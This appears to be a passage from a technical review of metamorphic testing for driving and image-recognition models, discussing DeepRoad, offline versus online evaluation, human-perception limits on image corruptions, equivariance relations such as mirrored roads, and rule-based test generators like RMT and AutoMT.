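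Their own program, DeepRoad, learns from real video what bad weather looks like. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained it on sunny frames from Udacity and on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain. The program compresses a sunny frame into a short code meant to describe the scene's content, and a second network turns the code into a snowy or rainy version of the same road.

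Like DeepTest, DeepRoad allows a tolerance, because Zhang and colleagues consider requiring an unchanged angle "too strong to be practical". But it compares the model's angle on the new frame with its angle on the old one, so a model passes if it is equally wrong on both frames. For the Chauffeur model in snow, the number of failures falls from 4,839 with a tolerance of 10 degrees to 653 with 40 degrees. For another model, Autumn, the number in rain is 5,279 at every tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees. So none of Autumn's changes in angle fell between 10 and 40 degrees, which looks more like an output jumping to an extreme value than ordinary trouble with rain. On DeepTest's scale, 40 degrees would be the difference between nearly full left and nearly full right, so DeepRoad may be measuring the angle on another scale.

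A realistic picture can still have the wrong label. In the conference version of their study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generating network is hard to control and may leave out trees or cars. If the driver was steering around a car that the network left out, the recorded angle no longer fits the scene. The network might also shift the edge of the road slightly to one side. Even in a flawless snow scene, snow may cover the lane markings, and the label would still be the angle that someone chose on a dry, sunny road. Zhang and colleagues print sample images so that readers can judge their quality, but they report no check of the angles.

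DeepRoad also includes a filter for use while driving, which rejects frames that look too different from the training images and advises the human driver to take over. With a suitable threshold, it rejected all the real rainy frames, 85% of the real snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. If the driver should take over in heavy snow, then no steering angle is correct for those frames, yet DeepRoad's tests still require the model to keep the angle it gave in the sun.

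### Whether single-frame errors matter on the road

DeepTest and DeepRoad judge a model one output at a time, without letting it steer a car. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call this offline testing. In online testing, the model steers a car, usually in a simulator. If the car turns too far left, the next frame shows the view from further left, and the model has to steer from there.

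In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a variety of models and let them drive to destinations in a simulated town. Average steering error was only weakly related to how well the models drove, and two models with the same error could drive dramatically differently. This is because errors to the left and right may cancel out, so that the car only weaves a little, whereas a small but steady error to one side eventually causes a crash.

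Codevilla and colleagues tried several other ways of scoring the steering angle. One scores only whether the model steers left, right or straight on. Another makes the tolerance proportional to the required angle, so it allows larger errors on sharp bends than on gentle ones. A third adds up the errors over time, weighting them more heavily at higher speeds. The best of their measures tracked driving quality over 60% better than mean squared error did. DeepTest's rule applies the same tolerance at any speed and on any bend, and scores each frame separately.

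Ul Haq and colleagues measured the disagreement. They ran three of the Udacity models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, through 90 simulated scenarios each. A model passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of the lane. They chose 2.5 degrees because, by their calculation, an error of that size takes a car a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. Their figure matches a car that travels 22.5 metres in a straight line, 2.5 degrees off course. If the front wheels stayed turned 2.5 degrees too far, the car would follow a curve and drift further, so the offline limit is, if anything, lenient.

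The offline and online verdicts differed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two of those 152 cases, the model passed offline but strayed too far online. In one scenario the error on every frame was below one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the offline verdict could replace the online one, but no rule they found was right more than 71% of the time.

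These models failed online, in the simulator, in 83% of all runs, perhaps partly because they had learned from real video. Runs that passed offline still failed online 77% of the time, compared with 97% for runs that failed offline. A large average error therefore reliably predicted online failure, but a small one was only weak evidence that the model would drive well. Passing offline might be a better sign for a model that drives better overall.

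A steering error in a single frame moves the car very little. At 30 km/h and 20 frames per second, a car covers about 42 centimetres between frames. If it heads 3.4 degrees off course for one frame, it drifts about 2.5 centimetres, which the next output can correct. Many of DeepTest's reported failures could therefore be real errors and still cause no harm on the road. But fog and rain affect every frame, and if they shift the steering output in the same direction each time, errors well inside the tolerance could take the car out of its lane.

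Online testing also avoids the need for a correct steering angle, because the tester only checks whether the car stayed in its lane. But it requires a simulator that can draw the view from wherever the car ends up. A recording contains only the views from the original driver's path, so testers who work with transformed recordings still have to decide which angle is right for each frame.

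## Letting human perception set the limits

DeepTest's ranges and DeepHunter's fractions are the researchers' own choices, and another team could defend quite different ones. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose measuring the limit instead. They take people as the standard because many vision systems do work that people normally do, such as driving. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the system's. To find how much frost or blur this allows, they show people altered pictures and look for the point where people's answers get worse.

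They argue that most earlier tests change the source image so little that people can hardly see the difference. Frost, glare and poor focus degrade real camera images, but a person can still make out a car through a good deal of frost.

### Choosing which changes to test

Hu and colleagues start from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Each entry names a part of the process (such as the light source or the camera), a property of that part, and a way the property can go wrong. For example, defocus blur matches entry 1018, which concerns the camera's focus. They drop the entries that a change to a single image cannot represent, such as those about timing or the number of cameras, which leaves 954 of the 1,470 entries.

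They then go through 50 ready-made transformations and find that 45 match a checklist entry. Of these, 31 can vary continuously in strength. To avoid testing the same hazard twice, they keep eight: changes to the red, green and blue values (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random grain). Since the checklist rules out only five of the 50, it mostly serves to justify a choice of transformation and does little to narrow it. A match also doesn't show how strong an effect such as frost gets in practice.

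### A score for lost visual information

A tester could express the limit as a setting of the transformation, such as 50 levels of added brightness. But the same setting can make a dark photograph clearer and wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore use a visual-change score, Δv, which compares the source image x with the follow-up image x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image

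Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VIF stands for Visual Information Fidelity, a measure of image quality from Sheikh and Bovik, in *Image Information and Visual Quality*. It divides the information that the brain could extract from the changed image by the information it could extract from the original. To estimate both, VIF splits the image into bands of coarser and finer detail. It treats the transformation as something that weakens the signal in each band and adds random noise, and it treats the eye as a further source of noise. For a single band, the ratio is

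VIF = log(1 + g²σ² / (σᵥ² + σₙ²)) / log(1 + σ² / σₙ²)

where σ² is the strength of the signal, g is the factor by which the transformation weakens it, σᵥ² is the noise the transformation adds and σₙ² is the noise of the eye. Suppose the signal is 15 times as strong as the eye's noise, and the transformation adds grain four times as strong as that noise without weakening the signal. The ratio is then log 4 / log 16, or one half, so Δv is 0.5. The full measure adds up the information over all bands before dividing. If a transformation strengthens the signal, as extra contrast can, VIF may rise above 1, and Δv counts the change as zero.

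A follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shows photographs with increasing frost. A trace of frost scores 0.005, and heavier layers score 0.71 and 0.96.

The score measures how much of the original picture is lost, not how hard the object is to recognise. A blurred car may lose nearly all its fine detail and still have the outline of a car. So researchers need an experiment to find which scores affect people's ability to recognise the object.

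*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, an earlier position paper by the same group (Hu, Salay and colleagues), proposed using a quality measure to find the limit without the experiment. They tried VSNR, which Δv also uses to decide whether a change is invisible, on a street scene. According to VSNR, Gaussian noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that variance means typical changes of 66 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. If they run from 0 to 255, it means typical changes of a quarter of one level.

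With a variance of 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the source image. Both differences count as failures under an invariance relation, but the second looks like a false failure because the expected output left out a car that was there.

### Asking about 2,000 people

In their 2022 study, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and had to choose "car" or "not car". The researchers limited the viewing time to make the comparison with a machine fair. For each transformation, they made 1,000 pairs of source and follow-up images from ImageNet, a labelled photo collection. Five people judged each picture, which gave 40,000 answers on source images and 40,000 on follow-up images.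 The researchers excluded answers from people who failed a qualification test or the sanity checks.

People also have to answer for the source images, because someone who sees a picture for a fifth of a second will sometimes miss a car even in a clear photograph. Only a drop in accuracy below that baseline can be attributed to the frost. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, so the study's measure of whether people kept their answer compares different people's answers to the clear and frosted images, rather than one person's answers to both.

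Hu and colleagues put the time at 1,000 seconds per transformation (5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each), compared with 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images. Their figure leaves out the source images and the time people take to respond. Shen and colleagues later report 5.55 hours for 2,000 images with five people each, or about two seconds per answer. This comes to 20,000 seconds per transformation, which is still a thirtieth of the labelling time.

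### Finding the point where answers get worse

The researchers sort the image pairs by Δv into equal intervals between 0 and 1 and smooth the results to reduce the effect of outliers. For each interval, they use a one-sided binomial test to calculate the probability of so few correct answers if people were as accurate as on the source images. The first interval where that probability is below 5% sets the limit. The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which would put nearly every limit in the first interval. But it also describes the limit as the point where performance "drops statistically significantly", and the published limits only make sense if the probability has to be below 5%.

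The procedure returns the upper end of the first interval in which people did measurably worse, so the human-tolerated range includes that interval. The limits are given to two decimal places, which suggests that the intervals are narrow. If so, including it hardly matters.

Each transformation gets two limits. The first, t_c, marks where people's accuracy falls. The second, t_p, marks where their answers stop agreeing with the answers on the source images as often as they do after minimal changes. "Minimal" here means the 5% of pairs with the lowest Δv. These are the limits for ImageNet in the paper's table:

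| Transformation | Limit for accuracy, t_c | Limit for keeping the answer, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For brightness, the text gives 0.8 and 0.86, while the table gives 0.87 for both. The table is probably more reliable, since the text cites it for the values.

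Most of the limits are high. Blur could remove 98% of the visual information in an image, as estimated by VIF, before people became measurably worse at spotting cars. The limits also differ a lot, from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for blur. Because people reach their limits at such different scores, Δv does not measure how hard a picture is to recognise, and a tester cannot apply the limit for frost to colour jitter.

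For frost between 0.84 and 0.91, the study finds that people are measurably less accurate, but it finds no measurable loss of agreement with the answers on clear images. With only two possible answers, accuracy can fall only if some answers change, so the gap between the two limits probably reflects what each test was able to detect. A cautious tester would use the smaller limit, 0.84, for both purposes.

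### Two requirements, with frost as the example

Hu and colleagues turn the limits into two requirements for a model.

**Correctness-preservation:** the model's accuracy on follow-up images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least its accuracy on the source images.

**Prediction-preservation** requires the model to keep its own earlier prediction on follow-up images with Δv ≤ t_p at least as often as it does after minimal changes.

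To check the first for frost, a tester adds frost of random strength to a set of clear photographs, keeps the frosted images with Δv up to 0.84, and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, scored 99.57% on the originals and 99.07% on the frosted images, a drop of 0.50 percentage points.

For the second, the tester keeps images with Δv up to 0.91 and compares the model's predictions on them with its predictions on the source images, so nobody has to supply labels. With ResNet50, 99.11% of predictions stayed the same, 0.09 points short of the 99.2% target. That target was the share that stayed the same under the faintest frost.

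Prediction-preservation resembles the usual invariance relation, but it applies to an average, so a model can change its predictions on some images and still satisfy prediction-preservation.

### How 13 models did

To allow for chance, the researchers repeat each measurement on many random batches of images. A model meets a requirement only if

shortfall + 1.645 · σ ≤ 0

where σ is the standard deviation of the shortfall. They tested 13 models in this way, some on ImageNet and some on CIFAR-10. None met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet the shortfalls in accuracy were between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 between 0.8 and 8. A few of the ImageNet models kept their answers slightly more often than the target, but not by enough to pass.

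This test is much harder than the one people took, because it treats a model as affected until the data rule out a drop, whereas people were treated as unaffected until the data proved one. In Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much spread, it would have had to score about one point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones to pass. It already scored 99.53% on the clean images, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have failed. By the standard used for people, the 0.45 points would not count as a drop.

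The shortfalls may also matter more than they seem to. ImageNet's validation set, the source of the test images, has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If about ten of those classes are cars and the batches kept the same proportions, only one image in a hundred showed a car. A model that never classified an image as a car would then score 99%, and a drop of half a percentage point could mean that a model missed half of the cars.

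Hu and colleagues find the failures unsurprising, since nobody had trained these models on changes across the full range that humans tolerate. They acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard a standard, but keep it to make the comparison fair. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), a later work from the same group, uses softer wording, saying that performance should remain "reasonably unaffected" by changes such as frost or dimmer light, which allows for a small drop.

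### Comparison with two standard benchmarks

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are public test sets of artificially damaged photographs, with five preset strengths for each kind of damage. Hu and colleagues compared the range of Δv in these sets with the range people tolerate, using separate limits for the small CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Benchmark | Wider than the human-tolerated range | Narrower than the human-tolerated range |
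|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Brightness | Gaussian noise, defocus blur, frost |
| CIFAR-10-C | Brightness, frost | Contrast, JPEG compression |

A benchmark with a wider range counts errors on images that people also have trouble with, and we may learn little about the model from some of those errors. A narrower range leaves out images that are harder for a model but that people can still handle. Shen and colleagues also found gaps within the range. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. For the nine kinds of damage they examined, ImageNet-C covered between 33% and 59% of the scale.

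Hu and colleagues argue that their requirements expose weaknesses that the benchmarks miss, because the models' rankings change. Some of the changes are substantial. A CIFAR-10 model called RLATAugMixNoJSD ranked second of seven on the benchmark for accuracy under JPEG compression, but last for keeping its answers. Other changes are doubtful. Hu and colleagues write that another model, RLAT, fell from first place under JPEG compression to last, but in their results table it is fifth for correctness-preservation and first for prediction-preservation.

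The ImageNet rankings for keeping answers under Gaussian noise mean very little, because all six models were within 0.13 percentage points of one another, while the standard deviation for ResNet50 alone was 0.45. The benchmark ranks models by accuracy on damaged images, whereas Hu and colleagues rank them by how far they fall from their own starting point, so a mediocre model can rank well under their method if the damage makes it only slightly worse.

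### A drop that the test cannot see

The human-tolerated range is the range in which the test found no drop in human accuracy, and a small experiment can easily miss a drop. Suppose people recognise 95% of the source images correctly, and an interval of Δv contains 50 answers. The test registers a drop only if at least six of the 50 are wrong. If people's true accuracy in that interval has fallen to 90%, that happens only 38% of the time. With 500 answers, the test would almost always detect the drop. A team that collects fewer answers will therefore tend to get a looser limit and may judge models on images that people misread.

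Chance can also make a limit too strict. When researchers test many intervals at the 5% level, one may show a drop by luck, and the first interval that shows a drop sets the limit. Smoothing reduces this risk, but luck might still explain why the contrast limit for keeping the same answer is 0.28, far below the accuracy limit of 0.77.

The later data suggest that small drops are common. For all 14 kinds of damage that Shen and colleagues studied, people's performance fell slowly from the start, then quickly after a turning point. Their method fits a curve that can never rise, which may create some of the slow decline. But if the decline is real, any visible damage affects people's performance at least slightly, and the limit is only the point where the loss became large enough to detect.

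Hu and colleagues do offer some evidence that the limits are stable. They twice drew a random 60% of the images, recalculated the human performance curves and found that the confidence intervals overlapped with those for the full set. This suggests that the limits don't depend heavily on which photographs were in the experiment. It is weaker evidence about sample size, because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with, and because the overlap again means only that no difference was found.

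A standard statistical remedy is to decide first how large a drop would be acceptable, say two percentage points, and then accept only the levels of change at which the data rule out a larger drop. A smaller experiment then gives a stricter limit on the changes, so a tester who wants to use stronger ones has to collect more answers.

### What an average says about one image

The limits describe averages over many photographs, and a single photograph may depart from them in either direction. A distant car may disappear under frost that leaves a nearby one clear, even if both images have the same Δv. Hu and colleagues open with pictures in which, they say, people easily recognise a car but ResNet50 does not. One of these has a Δv of 0.985, above every limit in their table.

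They reply that they are interested in typical cases, not rare ones, and that the requirements compare averages with averages. This is consistent, but it does not help a tester who needs to know whether a particular reported failure is real. The small shortfalls on ImageNet also remain a problem. A test that can miss a fall of several points in people's accuracy cannot show that a model's loss of half a point occurred on images people could still read. The model may have failed on the same images that people did.

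The average also depends on how the tester chooses the strengths. Hu and colleagues sample the settings of each transformation uniformly, which can produce many images at some values of Δv and few at others. A model that fails only in heavy frost will score well if most of the test images have light frost. Hu and colleagues point out that the right mixture depends on the application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

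### Why the score does not cover rotation

Like DeepHunter's pixel measures, VIF compares the two images place by place, so even a harmless rotation registers as a large loss of information. Hu and colleagues restrict Δv to changes that locally amount to a weaker signal plus Gaussian noise, and Shen and colleagues state that the score does not cover geometric changes. This excludes the rotations, shifts and slants in DeepTest and DeepHunter.

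Even some of the eight chosen transformations fit the description only loosely. JPEG compression produces visible blocks, and frost lays a pattern of ice crystals over the scene. Shen and colleagues consider frost and the other changes in their experiments well within VIF's scope.

The basic argument does not require VIF, however. A tester could show people images rotated by different angles and look for the angle at which their answers get worse. The limit would then be in degrees. The objection that the same setting affects different images differently would matter less for rotation than for brightness. A car detector would still need an equivariance relation for the car's position. The group's position paper proposed this kind of relation for changes that move objects.

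### Extending the method to object detection

An object detector has to find each object as well as name it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, divide the task into these two steps and set a requirement for each. The division works because precision, the share of the detector's reports that are right, is a product:

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what was found

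If neither factor falls when frost appears, their product cannot fall, so a detector that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for the whole task. However, a detector can meet the whole-task requirement while failing one of the other two. If its precision in finding objects drops from 0.90 to 0.85 while its precision in naming them rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.765, even though the detector has become worse at finding objects.

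People also do the two steps in separate experiments, drawing boxes in one and naming the contents of boxes in another. According to *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to the paper, the researchers find one limit for precision and one for recall, the share of real objects that people detect, and use the smaller. The limit for the whole task is the smallest of the limits for its steps.

The researchers checked 13 detectors. Two had the same overall score for detecting people, 0.39, but differed on the two requirements, each scored from 0 to 1. One scored 0.77 for finding and 0.84 for naming, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A team whose car must above all notice that something is in the road might prefer the second. The method still has the weaknesses of the limits it combines, and it does not yet cover steering, where the output is a single number.

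### Comparing whole curves with people

Shen and colleagues drop the single limit and compare people with models at every level of damage. They recruited 7,718 people, again showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and offered 16 categories instead of two. For each kind of damage they draw one curve for people, s_h(v), and one for the model, s_m(v), which give the share of correct answers at each value v of Δv. Their main measure is the share of human performance that the model matches:

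HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, s_h(v) − s_m(v)) dv / ∫ s_h(v) dv

A model that equals or beats people at every level of Δv scores 1. A lead at one level cannot make up for a deficit at another. Every level counts equally, so the mix of lightly and heavily damaged images in the test set no longer affects the result.

None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range. The gap was widest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85, so an image too noisy for people may still contain enough information for a model to label it correctly. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may well have closed more of the gap.

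Models did better than people at keeping their answers, and three of them did so at every level of Gaussian noise. Part of this lead is trivial, because a model normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, while two people who see a clear photograph for a fifth of a second may disagree. Every model is therefore ahead of people when the damage is slight.

Hu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that training on the full range of changes might enable models to meet their requirements. Shen and colleagues tried a small version of this with about 12,000 images. For a standard ResNet-50, the share of human accuracy it matched rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost, but the model was still well short of people on both.

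The study also offers a way to run fewer experiments with people. Their performance curves were statistically indistinguishable for four kinds of noise, and again for five kinds of blur, so a tester might measure one kind and reuse the result for the others. To find out which kinds belong together, the researchers ask people whether two damaged pictures have the same sort of damage, which takes about five minutes instead of more than five hours. Each model still needs a separate test for each kind, because most of the models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, though people did equally well with both.

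## Changing the expected output instead of limiting the change

Mirroring a photograph of a road changes most of its pixels, so the result would usually fall outside DeepHunter's limits. But the tester still knows the correct output, because the steering angle reverses. A large change can therefore make a good test if the tester can work out how it changes the correct output.

### Outputs that stay and outputs that move

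Let g be the function that turns the old output into the new expected one. The relation to check is then

f(T(x)) = g(f(x))

If g leaves every output unchanged, the relation is invariance, f(T(x)) = f(x). With any other known g, it is equivariance. For example, mirroring the road reverses the steering angle, so g(θ) = −θ. DeepRoad describes the general form, f(T(x)) = g(f(x)), and illustrates it with the sine function, for which sin(−i) = −sin(i). Its own tests use only invariance.

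When a model has several outputs, some may need to change with the image while others stay the same. In their position paper, Hu and colleagues use the example of an object detector, which reports a class and a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) for everything it finds. When an object moves, its box should move by the same distance, but its class and the size of the box should not change. The detector should also report the same set of objects as before. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) applies the same division to image transformations such as flips and rotations, keeping the class and transforming the markers of an object's location in the same way as the image.

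When an image W pixels wide is mirrored, a box that ran from x₁ to x₂ should run from W − x₂ to W − x₁. If a detector found a car between pixels 100 and 180 of an image 640 pixels wide, it should find one between pixels 460 and 540 of the mirrored image.

Rotation is harder to handle because detectors usually report upright boxes, which don't record the shape of the object inside. A ball 100 pixels across fills a 100 by 100 box. After a 45-degree rotation, the ball still fits a box of that size, but an upright box around the rotated corners of the old one measures 141 by 141. The correct box covers only half of that area, so a test that required a closer match would fail a perfect detector. No function g is exact, because the old box doesn't contain enough information to determine the new one.

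Hu and colleagues also require a range of permitted settings for both kinds of relation. Equivariance relations still need limits because an object shifted out of the picture has no correct box. *MarMot* (2023), a study of monitoring for driving systems, points out that a model can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both the original and the mirrored image is consistent.

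### Mirrored roads

For a steering model, the mirror test with a tolerance is

|f(mirror(x)) + f(x)| ≤ tolerance

Mirroring a road image can expose errors that invariance tests miss. Suppose a model always steers two degrees too far to the right. Brightening the image won't reveal this, because both outputs contain the same error. But if right counts as positive and the correct angle is θ, the model returns θ + 2 for the original image and −θ + 2 for the mirrored one. These add up to four degrees instead of zero. The test also catches a model that returns the same angle for every image, unless that angle is close to zero.

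The relation assumes that left and right are interchangeable, which is true of a road's geometry but often not of its traffic rules. Mirroring an image from a country that drives on the right puts the car on the left, with oncoming traffic to its right. A driver from that country might steer back across the road, while a British driver would carry on. A keep-right arrow at an obstacle points left after mirroring, and lettering becomes unreadable. A careful tester would apply the relation only to scenes without such features, such as an unmarked single-lane road, and only to cameras mounted in the middle of the car.

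Another option is to remove the features that break the symmetry. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) tests models that predict where people will go. It notes that mirroring a photograph would reverse the word "Slow" painted on a street, but the models receive a segmentation map, which labels each area by type and leaves out the lettering. The study calls its mirroring "label-preserving" because a tester could mirror the correct paths along with the map. In this report's terms, that is equivariance, because the correct path changes.

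### Shifted cameras

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes how NVIDIA used corrected steering angles to train DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. If a network is trained only on good driving, its training data has no images from a car that has strayed, so it cannot recover from its own small errors and the car slowly drifts off the road. The engineers therefore mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's image shows what the centre camera would capture if the car were too far to the left, so they paired that image with a command to steer right.

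The steering command is 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. It is negative for left turns, positive for right turns and zero on a straight path, where r would be infinite. For a shifted or rotated view, the engineers chose the value that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction in two seconds.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on this work, describes an even simpler first experiment. The team fixed three GoPro cameras to the bonnet and trained a network to tell whether an image came from the left, centre or right camera. To do this, the network had to detect sideways shifts.

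A rough calculation gives the size of the correction. Suppose the car is d metres off course and covers L metres in two seconds. If it follows one arc back towards the line for the first second and the opposite arc to straighten up in the next, it needs

1/r = 4d / L²

At 36 km/h the car covers 20 metres in two seconds, and correcting an error of half a metre requires a turn with a radius of 200 metres. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the front wheels must turn by about 0.8 degrees and the steering wheel by about 12 degrees. At twice the speed, a quarter of these angles is enough. The new angle therefore depends on the speed, so a tester cannot calculate it from the old angle and the shift alone.

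ARiSE-Lab's DeepTest, by contrast, assumes that a small shift of the image should leave the steering angle about the same. The tolerance determines whether the two assumptions conflict in practice. For the Chauffeur model, if the angles refer to the front wheels, a correction of 0.8 degrees is well within a tolerance of 3.4 degrees. If they refer to the steering wheel, a model that correctly steered back by 12 degrees could fail the test.

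Shifting every pixel sideways by the same amount makes the image look more like the view from a car that has turned than from one that has moved sideways in its lane. When a car moves sideways, the nearby road shifts a lot in the picture and the horizon hardly at all. With a 60-degree field of view and a frame 640 pixels wide, a shift of 50 pixels, half of DeepTest's maximum, corresponds to a turn of about five degrees. At 36 km/h, a car pointing five degrees away from the direction of the road drifts a metre sideways in just over a second, so a driver would steer to correct this.

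NVIDIA simulated views between DAVE-2's cameras by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but NVIDIA found that the distortions caused no significant problem in training. They could matter more in a test, because each distorted image can produce a false failure, whereas training averages over many images.

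### Rules that give only a direction

If a tester adds a pedestrian to a street, nobody can say exactly how fast the car should go, but it presumably should not speed up. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a program that turns such expectations into tests. The tester writes a rule in plain English, such as "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%." RMT determines which object to add and where, then turns the second half of the rule into an inequality. If v₁ is the model's speed for the source image and v₂ its speed for the follow-up image, "slow down" becomes v₁ > v₂, and the 30% version becomes (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ ≥ 0.3.

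Deng and colleagues tried seven rules on 942 frames from A2D2, a German driving dataset. RMT skips frames that do not suit a rule, such as those where another object already occupies the place for the new one. It made 3,846 follow-up images, on which three models failed at these rates:

| Change to the image | Expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Lower speed | 55% | 9% | 13% |
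| Speed limit sign at the roadside | Lower speed | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Speed at least 30% lower | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian, then a closer one | Lower speed, then lower still | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Lane lines removed | Same steering angle | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | Same steering angle | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Day changed to night | Lower speed | 93% | 29% | 24% |

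The 30% rule accounts for 510 of ResNet101's 941 failures. Deng and colleagues chose that figure themselves, and many drivers would not brake that hard for someone standing on the pavement. Even if the rule required only a 10% drop, ResNet101 would fail on 89% of the pedestrian images, so it usually slowed down only slightly.

The looser rule has the opposite weakness, because a model can satisfy it by chance. A model that did not respond to pedestrians, and whose speed output varied at random, would fail only about half the time. Epoch's failure rate of 55% is close to that. Deng and colleagues recognise the problem, and the rule with the closer pedestrian partly addresses it. Three random speeds fall in the required order only one time in six, so a model that passes is more likely to have responded to the pedestrian.

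Some rules also hold only in certain situations. Deng and colleagues say they took the sign rule from an official driver's handbook, but the Californian passage they quote is about yield signs, where every driver must slow down. Their version uses a speed limit sign, and a car already below the limit does not have to slow down for one.

To check the images and the rules, Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those with less than a year's driving experience. The drivers rated 345 pairs of images, along with VGG16's outputs, on a scale from 1 to 7. They found most of the images realistic, with average ratings of about 6 for added pedestrians and signs and 4.7 for buildings replaced with trees.

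They also rated how reasonable the model's new output was, without knowing whether RMT had reported a failure. If the rules matched drivers' judgement, reported failures should have received low ratings. The average rating was 5 for night scenes and 4, the middle of the scale, for trees. The median was 6 for all the other rules in the study, so drivers mostly considered the output reasonable where RMT had reported a failure. Deng and colleagues still conclude that the failures are probably real errors, but the drivers' ratings do not support this.

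The ratings are not strong evidence against the rules either, because the sample contained very few failures. Failures made up 5.36% of the pedestrian pairs and 6.90% of the pairs without lane lines, which is consistent with three out of 56 and four out of 58. Deng and colleagues plan to balance the sample in future work.

### Relations from traffic law

Writing relations by hand takes time, and people tend to think of the same few. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, use large language models instead. Their program, AutoMT, turns each traffic rule into a relation with three parts: the type of road, the change to make, and what the car should then do. Several models each propose a version, and a further check selects the one that fits the rule best. From 38 German and 72 Californian rules, AutoMT produced 46 kinds of change that led to usable tests, compared with nine in a set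 the researchers had compiled from earlier studies.

Three experts in metamorphic testing compared the relations with the traffic rules. They agreed or strongly agreed that the two matched in 93% of their ratings for Germany and 94% for California. One objection concerned a relation that requires the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is the same mistake as in RMT's sign rule. Another concerned a relation that requires the car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, so a stationary car would have to stay stopped. AutoMT deals with both by checking the car's recorded speed and using each relation only where it fits.

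Making the images proved harder than writing the relations. AutoMT edits a recorded frame, then uses a video generator to turn it into a short clip. Automatic checks compare the type of road before and after, look for contradictions in the relation and test whether the requested change is visible. Only 41% of the German clips and 48% of the Californian ones passed. Clips usually failed because the editor had not made the change properly. This problem also affected clips made from hand-made relations, which had pass rates of 50% and 39%. Better image editors should raise these pass rates.

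Liang and colleagues then showed 15 licensed drivers 118 of the clips that had passed. The drivers rated the clips' realism at 3.6 out of 5 on average and also judged whether the model's response was reasonable.

| | Drivers judged the response unreasonable | Drivers judged it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **AutoMT reported a failure** | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| **AutoMT reported a pass** | 19.0% | 36.9% |

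Liang and colleagues call 14.8% the false positive rate, but it is a share of all cases. The drivers judged about a third of the reported failures (14.8 out of 44.1) to be false, and about a third of the passes. The drivers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so their verdicts are a rough standard.

In one false failure, AutoMT added snow and reported an error because the model kept its speed, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. Liang and colleagues maintain that a car should in principle slow down in snow. In one false pass, AutoMT added a red light and the model slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. A relation that specifies only the direction of a change will accept a response that is far too small.

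### Altered traffic lights

The expected output can be much more exact when the model only has to describe the scene. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors that find traffic lights and report their state. It uses an invariance relation for weather and camera effects and an equivariance relation for changes to the lights, where the program updates the label as it edits the image.

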